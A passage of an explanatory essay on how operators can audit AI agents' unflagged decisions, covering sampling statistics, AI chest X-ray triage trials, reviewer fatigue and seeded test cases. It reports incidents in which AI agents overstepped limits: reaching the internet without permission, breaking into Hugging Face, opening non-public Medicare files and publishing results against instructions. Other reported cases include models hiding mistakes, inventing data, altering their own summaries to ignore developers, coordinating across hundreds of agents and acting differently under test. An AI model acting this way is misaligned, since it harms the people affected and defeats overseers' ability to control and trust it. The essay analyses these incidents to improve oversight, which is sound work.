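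The limit means that if the agent had missed more than 585 cases, the chance of a clean sample would have been below 5 per cent. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the agent missed fewer than 585. A shop with other evidence may reasonably expect far fewer misses. For example, if clerks checked every refund before the agent arrived and usually found about 500 problem cases a month, a total of 985 would be surprising. But that evidence would lose its value if thieves discovered that the agent was easier to fool than the clerks.

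Finding no problems in a random sample of 500 unflagged cases is weak evidence that the agent flags problem cases at all. If the agent had flagged nothing and all 500 problem cases were among the 100,000 unflagged ones, the sample would still miss all of them about 8 per cent of the time.

### How many cases to check

Larger samples help, but the cost rises quickly. The table assumes that each review costs £5, as before, and that auditors recognise every problem case they see. If they miss some, the samples have to be larger.

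| Unflagged cases checked | Cost | Chance of finding at least one of the 100 missed cases | Upper limit on missed cases if the sample is clean | Lowest flag sensitivity consistent with that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | £2,500 | 40% | 585 | 41% |
| 1,000 | £5,000 | 64% | 292 | 58% |
| 2,900 | £14,500 | 95% | 100 | 80% |
| 10,000 | £50,000 | Over 99.9% | 28 | 93% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the missed cases, the shop would have to check about 2,900 randomly chosen unflagged cases, more than the 2,000 flagged cases it already reviews. Finding one would show only that the agent misses some cases. On average the sample would contain three of the missed cases, too few for a good estimate of the total.

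An estimate good enough to act on requires even more reviews. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of the missed cases. If it contained exactly ten, the shop would estimate that the agent had missed 98 in all, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 47 to 180. Flag sensitivity would be between roughly 69 and 89 per cent. The reviews would cost £50,000, as much as the shop would lose if all 500 problem cases went through at £100 each.

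The shop can spread the checking over several months by combining its monthly samples. If it checks 500 cases a month for six months, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missed case. But by then the agent will have missed about 600. The calculation also treats the six months as a single period, which is reasonable only if neither the agent nor its cases have changed much. An operator that switches to a new model every few months would have to start a new sample after each switch.

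Under the rule of three, the upper limit on the residual rate depends on the number of cases in the sample. The total number of cases hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so the percentage of cases checked, which many firms use to describe their audits, is a poor guide to what an audit can prove. A retailer a hundred times the size of the shop could also check 500 unflagged cases, find nothing wrong and conclude that its residual rate was below 0.6 per cent. It would be checking one unflagged case in 19,600 and could still be missing up to 58,500 cases a month.

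### Checking some types of case more heavily

Problems often cluster in certain types of case. The shop's agent might handle ordinary returns well but make mistakes when a customer returns part of a discounted bundle. If the shop suspects this, it can divide the unflagged cases into types and choose how many of each to check, a method called stratified sampling.

Suppose that all 100 missed cases are among 1,000 bundle returns, so one in ten of these returns is a problem. If the shop checks 500 cases in proportion to the size of each type, about five will be bundle returns. The chance that at least one of the five is a problem case is

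$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

which is almost the same as with a simple random sample. If it checks 50 bundle returns instead, the chance is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995.$$

The shop still reviews 500 cases in total. To make room for the extra bundle returns, it checks 450 other cases instead of 495, which raises the upper limit for those cases only slightly, from about 0.61 to 0.67 per cent.

Results from a stratified sample have to be scaled up separately for each group. If auditors find five problem cases among the 50 bundle returns and none among the other 450 cases, the shop should estimate that 10 per cent of the 1,000 bundle returns, or 100 cases, are problems. If it ignored the oversampling of bundle returns and divided five by 500, it would get 1 per cent, apply that rate to all unflagged cases and wrongly conclude that the agent had missed 980 problem cases.

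Stratifying helps only if somebody suspects the right type of case. If the shop uses the 50 reviews on umbrella returns, and umbrellas cause no trouble, its chance of finding a problem case is about 37 per cent, slightly below the 40 per cent it would have had without stratifying. The shop should still be willing to guess, because a right guess would raise its chance far more than a wrong one would lower it. It could start with products or policies that have changed recently, or with types of case that the agent almost never flags.

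Stratifying the sample helps catch rare disasters only if the record shows which cases could be disastrous. Suppose one of the 100 missed cases is a £20,000 refund to a thief. A random sample of 500 has about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it. If one such case occurred every month, the audit would find one about every 16 years. Auditors would have to check 95 per cent of all unflagged cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in the month it happened.

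A limit on large refunds would catch this case, but not a disaster that looks ordinary, such as a £12 refund accompanied by an email that sends one customer another customer's address and bank details. Checking every email before it goes out protects against such cases far better than a random sample does.

### Measured misses in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence on how many problem cases an AI system leaves unflagged. Hospitals are short of radiologists, and several companies sell software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. If the software could report the normal ones alone, radiologists would read only the rest. This software classifies images and is not an agent, but the arrangement is the same as the shop's. Researchers can test it while radiologists still read every image, so they also have a radiologist's reading of each case the software would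 set aside.

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which the software ran in the background without affecting patients' care, at five UK National Health Service hospital sites. Over 12 months, the software examined 63,083 X-rays and classified 12,422, or 20 per cent, as normal. Experts reviewed the cases in which the software and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

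Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05 per cent, which is 31 misses divided by all 63,083 X-rays. For a patient whose X-ray the software called normal, the residual rate is more relevant. It is 31 divided by the 12,422 X-rays called normal, or 0.25 per cent. The residual rate is five times the miss rate because the software flagged four out of five X-rays. At the shop the two rates are nearly equal, because the agent flags only 2 per cent of cases.

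The definition of a miss matters even more. Storey and colleagues also report a negative predictive value of 94 per cent, meaning that the radiologist's report agreed with 94 per cent of the software's normal verdicts. By that standard, the residual rate is 6 per cent. Some of the disagreements were not real, because the program that labelled the radiologists' reports had misread 412 of them, and many of the others were clinically unimportant. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, note that radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, because what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be for a healthy young one. An operator has the same difficulty deciding what counts as a problem case, and should settle the definition before the audit begins.

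The 31 misses are also a minimum. Experts looked only at cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, so an abnormality that both missed would have counted as a correct normal result. There may be a fair number of these, since routine radiology reports identified only 72.3 per cent of abnormal X-rays in a Danish study reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026).

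In a much larger trial in Moscow between May and September 2024, three AI products sorted 575,549 preventive chest examinations, which radiologists also reported in the usual way. *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the products classified 315,491 examinations as normal and that expert checks found 411 misses among these, or 0.13 per cent. Of these misses, 290 were clinically significant, or 0.09 per cent of the examinations classified as normal.

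Before the trial, the researchers had set all three products to a sensitivity of 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 100 to 100. A test on a limited number of images can't justify that interval, unless rounding explains it. Even if a product had found every abnormality in 1,000 abnormal images, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the rule of three.

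Vasilev and colleagues' review lets readers compare the Moscow trial with two other very large studies. One is an Indian study, *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (2025), and the other comes from visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates.

| | X-rays | Set aside as normal | Misses among those set aside | Residual rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 290 | 0.09% | 99.9% |
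| India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 1,011 | 0.10% | 66.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 749 | 0.08% | 96.2% |

The residual rates are almost identical, yet the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays and the Moscow products apparently missed one in a thousand. The Indian system's residual rate was low mainly because only 0.3 per cent of its X-rays were abnormal. In a smaller example from *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, four of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the AI found three. Of its negative results, 99.7 per cent were correct, but a system that called every image normal would have been correct 98.8 per cent of the time.

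The sensitivities in the table are uncertain. The reviewers had to reconstruct most of the counts from other published figures, and they rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low. They also judged the Indian and Emirati studies to have a high risk of bias. In live use at hospitals, radiologists see the Indian system's findings and accept or reject them, so their readings are not independent of the software.

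The Moscow sensitivity of 99.9 per cent looks too high for a different reason. In the review, all 260,058 examinations flagged by the products count as truly abnormal, which would mean there were no false alarms. That is hard to believe, because the researchers had tuned the products to miss nothing, regardless of false alarms. According to the review, between 1 and 20 per cent of chest X-rays usually show disease. If that were true in Moscow, the 290 misses would imply a sensitivity of between about 95 and 99.7 per cent.

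Vasilev and colleagues, some of whom also ran the Moscow trial, nevertheless conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. Their confidence is hard to reconcile with their own low rating of the evidence. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which tested such systems on public and private datasets from several countries, is more cautious. It concludes that its results do not support treating current systems as interchangeable, standalone tools for ruling out disease.

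An operator might also use the Moscow misses to choose which types of case to check more heavily. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (2025), in *Errors in Automated Triage of Preventive Chest Scans*, had two experienced radiologists re-examine all 411 misses with the patients' medical histories. The largest group was 188 missed infiltrates, abnormal patches in the lung that can indicate pneumonia or tuberculosis. In 161 of these cases, the patient's records included signs of an acute respiratory illness, such as a fever and crackling sounds in the lungs, but the software had only the image.

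The researchers conclude that such patients should have a diagnostic examination and be left out of automatic sorting. A hospital that kept sorting them could at least check many more of their X-rays. To know how much this would help, it would also need to count the patients with the same signs whose X-rays really were normal. The shop could look for similar clues in information its agent does not use, such as earlier disputes over the same customer's account.

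### When radiologists stop reading

These measurements depend on radiologists reading every X-ray, which they would no longer do under autonomous reporting. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals could then no longer compare the software's results with radiologists' reports. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal, because staff report too few medical device incidents for hospitals to rely on those reports. The question is still hypothetical in the United Kingdom because the law requires a person to sign off each report.

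In the NHS trial, there were 31 significant misses among the 12,422 X-rays set aside in a year. Radiologists would need to reread a random sample of about 1,140 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. A hospital with a fifth as many X-rays would set aside about 2,500, including six misses, and would need to reread nearly 1,000 of them. Smaller operators therefore save proportionally less work if they want the same assurance.

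Nash and colleagues warn that the software can get worse when a hospital's patients or equipment change, and this is even harder to detect. If radiologists reread 1,000 of the 12,422 X-rays each year, they would find two or three misses in an average year, or about five if the miss rate doubled. But they would also find five or more about one year in ten when nothing had changed, so the hospital could not tell from one bad year whether the software had got worse.

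## Problems that reviewing single cases after the fact does not reveal

Suppose the shop checked every unflagged case at the end of each month. Its auditors would find the £20,000 refund, but the thief would already have the money. Only a check before the payment could stop the theft. A complete audit can also miss patterns that appear only across several cases and facts that nobody recorded, and its findings may not apply if the agent changes the next month.

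### How long a fault lasts before an audit finds it

An audit of 500 unflagged cases has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the 100 problem cases that the agent misses each month. If the first one that auditors find leads the shop to the underlying fault, the average wait is

$$1(0.4) + 2(0.6)(0.4) + 3(0.6)^2(0.4) + \dots = \frac{1}{0.4} = 2.5 \text{ months}.$$

By then the agent has missed 250 problem cases, which cost £25,000. Some faults last much longer than the average, and more than one in five remain undetected after three audits.

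A larger sample shortens the wait, but even a monthly audit certain to find the fault would leave it running for the first month. The shop could instead spread the same 500 reviews over four weekly audits. Each would have a 12 per cent chance of finding a problem case, and the average wait would fall from ten weeks to a little over eight. The gain is small, but the shop may as well make the change, since it needs no extra reviews.

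These figures assume that the shop acts on the first problem case it finds. It may well treat a single bad refund as a one-off and look for a cause only after finding a second, which takes 4.4 months on average with monthly audits.

OpenAI also had an early warning but did not respond quickly enough. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet without permission by 26 May 2026, and that an internal team noticed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours. A monthly audit would almost certainly have come too late to interrupt them. But OpenAI has since acknowledged that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

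Reviewers cannot undo some mistakes, even when they find them quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other people working on the same problem had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. That leak probably did little harm, but a leak of a customer's bank details would be just as hard to reverse.

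### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

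| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
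| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. OpenAI then took 29 days to tell the government, and the agency took five more days to act.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. No routine audit had found it, and without that attack it might have stayed hidden for much longer. The government had not noticed the breach either, and its investigation will examine why its systems failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

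The direct harm seems to have been small. Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But the weakness was still there when the agency tested for it in September, so someone malicious could have exploited it in the meantime.

Much of the response concerns the 29 days rather than the 54. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Presumably he meant days after discovering a breach, so his statement does not cover how long Anthropic would take to discover one.

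Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Such a duty would have helped here, since OpenAI could have told the government about a month earlier than it did, but companies cannot report breaches they have not found. OpenAI's other commitments address undetected breaches more directly. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and plans more monitoring while it trains new models.

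### Patterns that no single case contains

Some harm stays hidden even when auditors read every case promptly. Suppose a lender's agent decides 20,000 loan applications a month, half from each of two districts whose applicants have similar incomes and debts. It approves 70 per cent of applications from the first district and 67 per cent from the second, because it decides close cases against applicants from the second slightly more often. As a result, about 300 people a month miss out on a loan.

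Each refusal is defensible because a sensible lender could have decided the application either way. A reviewer who saw only one refusal would have no reason to change it, so it would not count as a problem case. Auditors could read all 20,000 files one at a time, find a residual rate of zero and never notice the bias.

Comparing approval rates does reveal it. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates and $n$ is the number of applications from each district, then the margin of error for the gap between them, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about

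$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With a full month of data, or 10,000 applications from each district, the margin of error is 1.3 percentage points, so a three-point gap is clear. With one week of data, the margin is 2.6 points, which would often leave the lender in doubt. With an audit sample of 250 applications from each district, it is about eight points, so a three-point gap can't be distinguished from chance. The lender should therefore examine a whole month of decisions. Software can do this using only the district and outcome recorded in the log.

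A gap between districts does not prove bias, because applicants in one district may have less secure jobs. The lender has to compare people in similar circumstances. It also has to choose which groups to compare. A lender that looks only at districts may never notice that its agent is harder on older applicants.

Harm can also arise when several agents each do something reasonable. Suppose a customer's coat is lost in the post. The shop's refund agent returns the £80 she paid, and its delivery agent sends her another coat. Each follows its own policy and leaves a record that looks correct, but the customer now has both the coat and the money. If the shop audits one action in 196, it has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of auditing both of these actions. An auditor who opens the full order for either action would see the mistake, so the shop should have auditors review orders instead of actions.

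When an agent works for hours or days, some problems may be visible only in a review of the whole session. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its controls had checked each action separately, so it added a monitor that tracks the session as it develops.

When agents work together, reviewing one agent's complete session may not be enough. In the events around the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments involved. A reviewer could have objected to many of the individual messages, but could not have learned from one agent's log how many others had joined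 in. When the messages caused an outage in an internal service, OpenAI investigated the outage and locked down the service without yet understanding the full scale of the activity.

The right unit of review depends on the pattern:

| Unit of review | Example of what it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Single case | A refund to somebody who did not buy the goods |
| Whole order | A refund from one agent and a replacement from another |
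| Session | Permitted steps that together get round an instruction |
| Week or month of decisions | A slightly higher refusal rate for one district |
| Group of agents | Cooperation between agents that should work separately |

Whole sessions or months take longer to review than single cases, and there are fewer of them. The shop has 98,000 unflagged cases a month to sample from, but only one monthly pattern to examine. An operator therefore cannot replace single-case audits with these larger reviews, and has to divide its reviewers' time between the two.

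### What the record leaves out

Whatever unit they review, auditors can judge only what the record contains. If a customer returns a different coat from the one in the order and the agent never opens the photograph, the agent may write in its summary only that the return was within thirty days and that it paid the refund. Both statements are true, and an auditor who reads only the summary will approve the case.

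Reading more summaries doesn't correct this. Suppose half of the 100 missed problem cases look sound in the agent's summaries. If the auditors checked the summaries of all 98,000 unflagged cases, at a cost to the shop of £490,000, they would find only the other 50. They would conclude that the agent had flagged 400 out of 450 problem cases, a flag sensitivity of 89 per cent, when it had actually flagged 400 out of 500, or 80 per cent.

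A log that the surrounding software keeps is better evidence of what the agent did. The payment system can record the refund and the file store can record each photograph the agent opens, whether or not the agent mentions them. For the coat, the two kinds of record compare as follows:

| Auditor's question | Agent's summary | Surrounding system's log |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent refund? | The amount the agent reports | The amount that left the account |
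| Did it open the photograph? | Only if the agent mentions it | Yes or no, if the system records file access |
| Did it notice the wrong coat? | Perhaps | No direct evidence |
| Why did it pay? | The agent's explanation, which may be wrong | No direct evidence |
| Which coat was in the parcel? | What the agent inferred | Nothing, unless the warehouse recorded it |

The shop needs both the log and the agent's summary, because the log contains no explanations and the summary may leave out inconvenient facts. Comparing them is often effective, as Yang and colleagues showed by using an automated checker on coding agents' reports. The agent must not be able to edit the log, or it could leave out inconvenient facts there too.

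OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which models falsified material that a reviewer might rely on. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which summarises reporting by Axios, describes models that hid mistakes, made up missing historical data and concealed differences between versions of their sources while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model, which was unreleased, altered 27 of its own context summaries, the notes that carry information forward when a task is too long for the model to process at once. It added instructions, such as one to ignore messages from its developers.

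These incidents do not show how often models falsify records, because the report does not give the total number of summaries or training runs. But altered context summaries are a particular problem for auditors because they can change the agent's later work as well as the account of its earlier work. To detect alterations, an auditor would have to compare the summaries with the original messages.

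An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI models to help analyse records of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called this analysis "very credulous" and said the agents' reasoning often swayed it. METR's models may have been easier to persuade because they were similar to the models under investigation. A sensible precaution is to work out from the log what the agent did before reading its reasoning.

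In the same investigation, OpenAI gave METR records from only the week of the attack, although the events leading up to it had stretched over two months. METR therefore could not independently check what happened in the earlier weeks. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth.

Operators also have to keep logs long enough to trace faults they discover late. OpenAI could discover the June breach in August because it still had the records. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company is now searching about 50 petabytes of data and has alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI has said the review will take months. A refund agent produces far less data, but the shop might still delete its logs after a month. If it then found a fault that began 2.5 months earlier, it would have records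 for only about 100 of the 250 missed problem cases and could not trace the rest.

### When the agent or its cases change

Even a thorough audit of a complete log covers only the agent that did the work and the cases it received at the time, so its findings can quickly go out of date. OpenAI saw this when it began using a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused internal use of the model after seeing it in practice.

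The earlier models had in effect raised a flag by stopping. An operator that switched to the new model and counted only how often it asked for help might have seen the drop in interruptions as an improvement. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, until it trained them to do better. Good results from short sessions are therefore weak evidence of how even the same model will perform in long ones.

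A falling flag rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose the shop installs a new version of its agent, and flags drop from 2,000 to 1,500 a month while the number of problem cases stays at 500. The agent may still flag 400 of them and raise 500 fewer needless flags, which would be an improvement. Or it may now flag only 300 of them, along with 1,200 sound cases, and miss 200 instead of 100.

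An agent's flag rate can fall because it receives fewer difficult cases, even if its ability has not changed. Suppose it flags 11 per cent of returns without a receipt and 1 per cent of all others. With 10,000 returns without a receipt and 90,000 others, it raises 2,000 flags. If the number without a receipt falls to 5,000 and the total stays the same, it raises 1,500, a quarter fewer.

Several observations can help the shop tell these explanations apart:

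| | Fewer needless flags | Fewer problems noticed | Fewer difficult cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem cases in the review queue | 400 | 300 | May fall |
| Problem cases among those unflagged | 100 | 200 | May fall |
| Flag rate for each type of case | Falls for some types | Falls for some types | Stays the same |
| Last month's known problem cases, run again | Flags nearly all | Flags about three-quarters | Flags nearly all |

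The shop should start with the flag rate for each type of case, because software can calculate it from the log. If the rate has stayed the same for every type, a change in the mix of cases explains the fall. If it has dropped for some types, the agent may have become more accurate or started missing more problems. The count of problem cases in the queue does not show which, because fewer such cases may have arrived.

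A new audit of 10,000 unflagged cases would measure the difference directly, but it would be slow and cost £50,000. The sample would contain about ten problem cases if the agent had improved and about twenty if it had begun to notice fewer of them.

Rerunning old cases takes much less work. The shop already has 400 problem cases that the previous version flagged and reviewers confirmed, so it can give 50 of them to the new version in a test system that cannot make payments. If the new version detects only three-quarters of such cases, it will flag 37 or 38 of the 50 on average. If it is as good as the old version, it should flag nearly all of them.

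An agent may act differently on a second run, so the result needs to be interpreted with some care. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test new safeguards, it warned that the model would not necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect copies of the original environment. The shop could run each case several times to allow for this, but it would still learn only whether the agent had lost an ability it used to have. The 400 cases include none that the old version missed and no new types of fraud. To catch those, the shop needs evidence that does not depend on the agent, such as a warehouse count of which refunded goods came back.

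Models can also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so an agent may flag more cases in a replay than in ordinary work. Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling real cases after the agent has finished them, because the agent cannot identify in advance which ones will be chosen. However, it may still take more care with the kinds of cases that seem likely to be audited.

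## How well people review the cases that reach them

So far, the shop's reviewers have recognised every problem case they opened. Suppose they recognise only half of the 400 problem cases the agent flags. The shop would then stop 200 of its 500 problem cases a month instead of 400, even though the agent flags equally well. It would also calculate a flag precision of 10 per cent instead of 20, and might wrongly conclude that the agent raises too many needless flags.

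### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people review an agent's actions before approving them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

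Just 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The classifier that acts as the monitor in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
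| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Habit could still plausibly explain much of the drop.

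In Anthropic's data on real users, people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. The high approval rate alone is little evidence of careless review, because most commands are safe and a careful person would approve those too. Users may reject more plans partly because they prefer a different design, whereas hardly anyone has a preference about a command that lists files. A plan also explains what the agent intends to do, which gives users something to disagree with and may lead them to read it more closely. A flagged refund with a stated reason may get the same closer reading, but Anthropic did not test this.

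Many users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold for the shop. Anthropic sells the product, and the study supported its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. They were also approving single actions, almost all routine, whereas the shop's reviewers see cases the agent has already flagged as unusual. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

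The study is better evidence of how people do when they answer the same question dozens of times and the right answer is nearly always yes. For a tester who had already seen 50 ordinary prompts, the dangerous one was less than 2 per cent of the total. The shop's auditors have a similar job, but their problem cases are far rarer.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied this difficulty for two decades in visual search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used displays somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in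 Correctable Search*, got similar results when people searched for tools among toys, fruit and clothing. Participants missed 10 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 19 per cent when a tenth did and 31 per cent when 2 per cent did.

When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they become worse at telling them from other objects, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, measures the two separately. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand much more evidence when targets are rare, while their ability to tell targets from other objects does not reliably change.

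A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an auditor forms an impression of how suspicious each refund is, on a numerical scale. The scores of sound cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of problem cases follow one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the auditor objects to any case that scores above $t$, then

$$\text{problem cases missed} = \Phi(t-2.5), \qquad \text{sound cases challenged} = 1-\Phi(t),$$

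where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $t$ at 1.25, the auditor misses 11 per cent of problem cases and challenges 11 per cent of sound ones. In a sample of 1,000 cases with one problem among them, that means about 106 needless challenges. Raising $t$ to 2.5 reduces them to about six, but the auditor now misses half of the problem cases. The auditor is as skilled as before, and it is easy to see why anyone would tire of raising a hundred false alarms to find one bad refund.

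The size of the effect at the shop is hard to predict. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of displays, and few went below 1 per cent. Smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results. The effect was also larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Auditors seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

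The closest match to the shop's audit is a smartphone game, Airport Scanner, in which players search luggage for illegal items. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a study of millions of trials from the game, found that detection fell steeply for the rarest items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted an item 92 per cent of the time if it appeared in more than 1 per cent of trials, but only 27 per cent of the time if it appeared in less than 0.15 per cent. These frequencies are for individual items, and the chance that a bag contained any illegal item was higher. The shop's reviewers may therefore miss more than its overall rate of problem cases suggests, because any one type of fraud will be rarer than problem cases as a whole.

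A game player looks at a bag for a few seconds, while a reviewer at the shop spends ten minutes on a case. Some of the misses in these experiments were slips made in haste. Fleck and Mitroff let half of their participants press a key to correct their previous answer. After corrections, these people missed only 10 per cent of the rarest tools, so they had often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong button. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. The shop could easily add a button that lets a reviewer reopen the last case, but it should not expect the button to solve the problem.

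Slow, expert readers seem to be affected too. In a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe, described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, experts missed 30 per cent of cancers in ordinary clinical work but only 12 per cent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, shorter stints might help auditors more than instructions to be suspicious. None of this research involved people reading refund files, so the shop would have to measure its own reviewers.

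### The queue is easier than the audit

In the shop's review queue, one case in five is a problem case, so a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case sees one about every 50 minutes. Among unflagged cases, only one in 980 is a problem case. At the same pace, an auditor would see one about every 163 hours on average, which is more than a month's work. A diligent auditor could therefore check unflagged cases for five weeks and correctly find no problems.

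Staying attentive is therefore harder in the audit than in the flagged queue. A reviewer who has spent the morning on flagged cases may do better at the audit than someone who audits all day, if finding problems in the queue leads them to expect more. Mixing flagged and unflagged cases in one unlabelled stream would help more. If the shop checked 6,000 unflagged cases alongside the 2,000 flagged ones, about 5 per cent of the stream would be problem cases.

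Imperfect recognition also increases the number of cases that the shop has to audit. Perfect auditors needed about 2,900 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missed problem. If auditors recognise a share $q$ of the problem cases they see, the required sample becomes

$$n \approx \frac{2{,}900}{q}.$$

An auditor who recognises half of the problem cases needs to review about 5,800 cases, which doubles the cost from £14,500 to £29,000. If the auditor recognises only 27 per cent, as the game players did with the rarest items, the sample grows to about 10,700 cases and the cost to over £53,000, which is more than all 500 problem cases would cost the shop.

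A clean audit is also weaker evidence when auditors overlook problem cases. If they recognise only half of the problem cases they see, finding none in a sample of 500 is only as strong a result as finding none in a sample of 250 with perfect auditors. The upper limit on the residual rate rises from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, or about 1,170 missed cases a month. The shop needs an estimate of $q$ to make this correction, and it cannot get one from the audit itself because auditors record the problem cases they overlook as sound.

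### Measuring recognition with seeded cases

Airports measure how well their screeners recognise threats by using software to insert pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which many countries require and the industry calls threat image projection. If a screener spots an inserted picture, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Screeners in the United States whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take more training.

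The shop could do the same with seeded cases, which are known problem cases placed among real ones. The dangerous prompt in Anthropic's study was a seeded case in this sense. The procedure would be:

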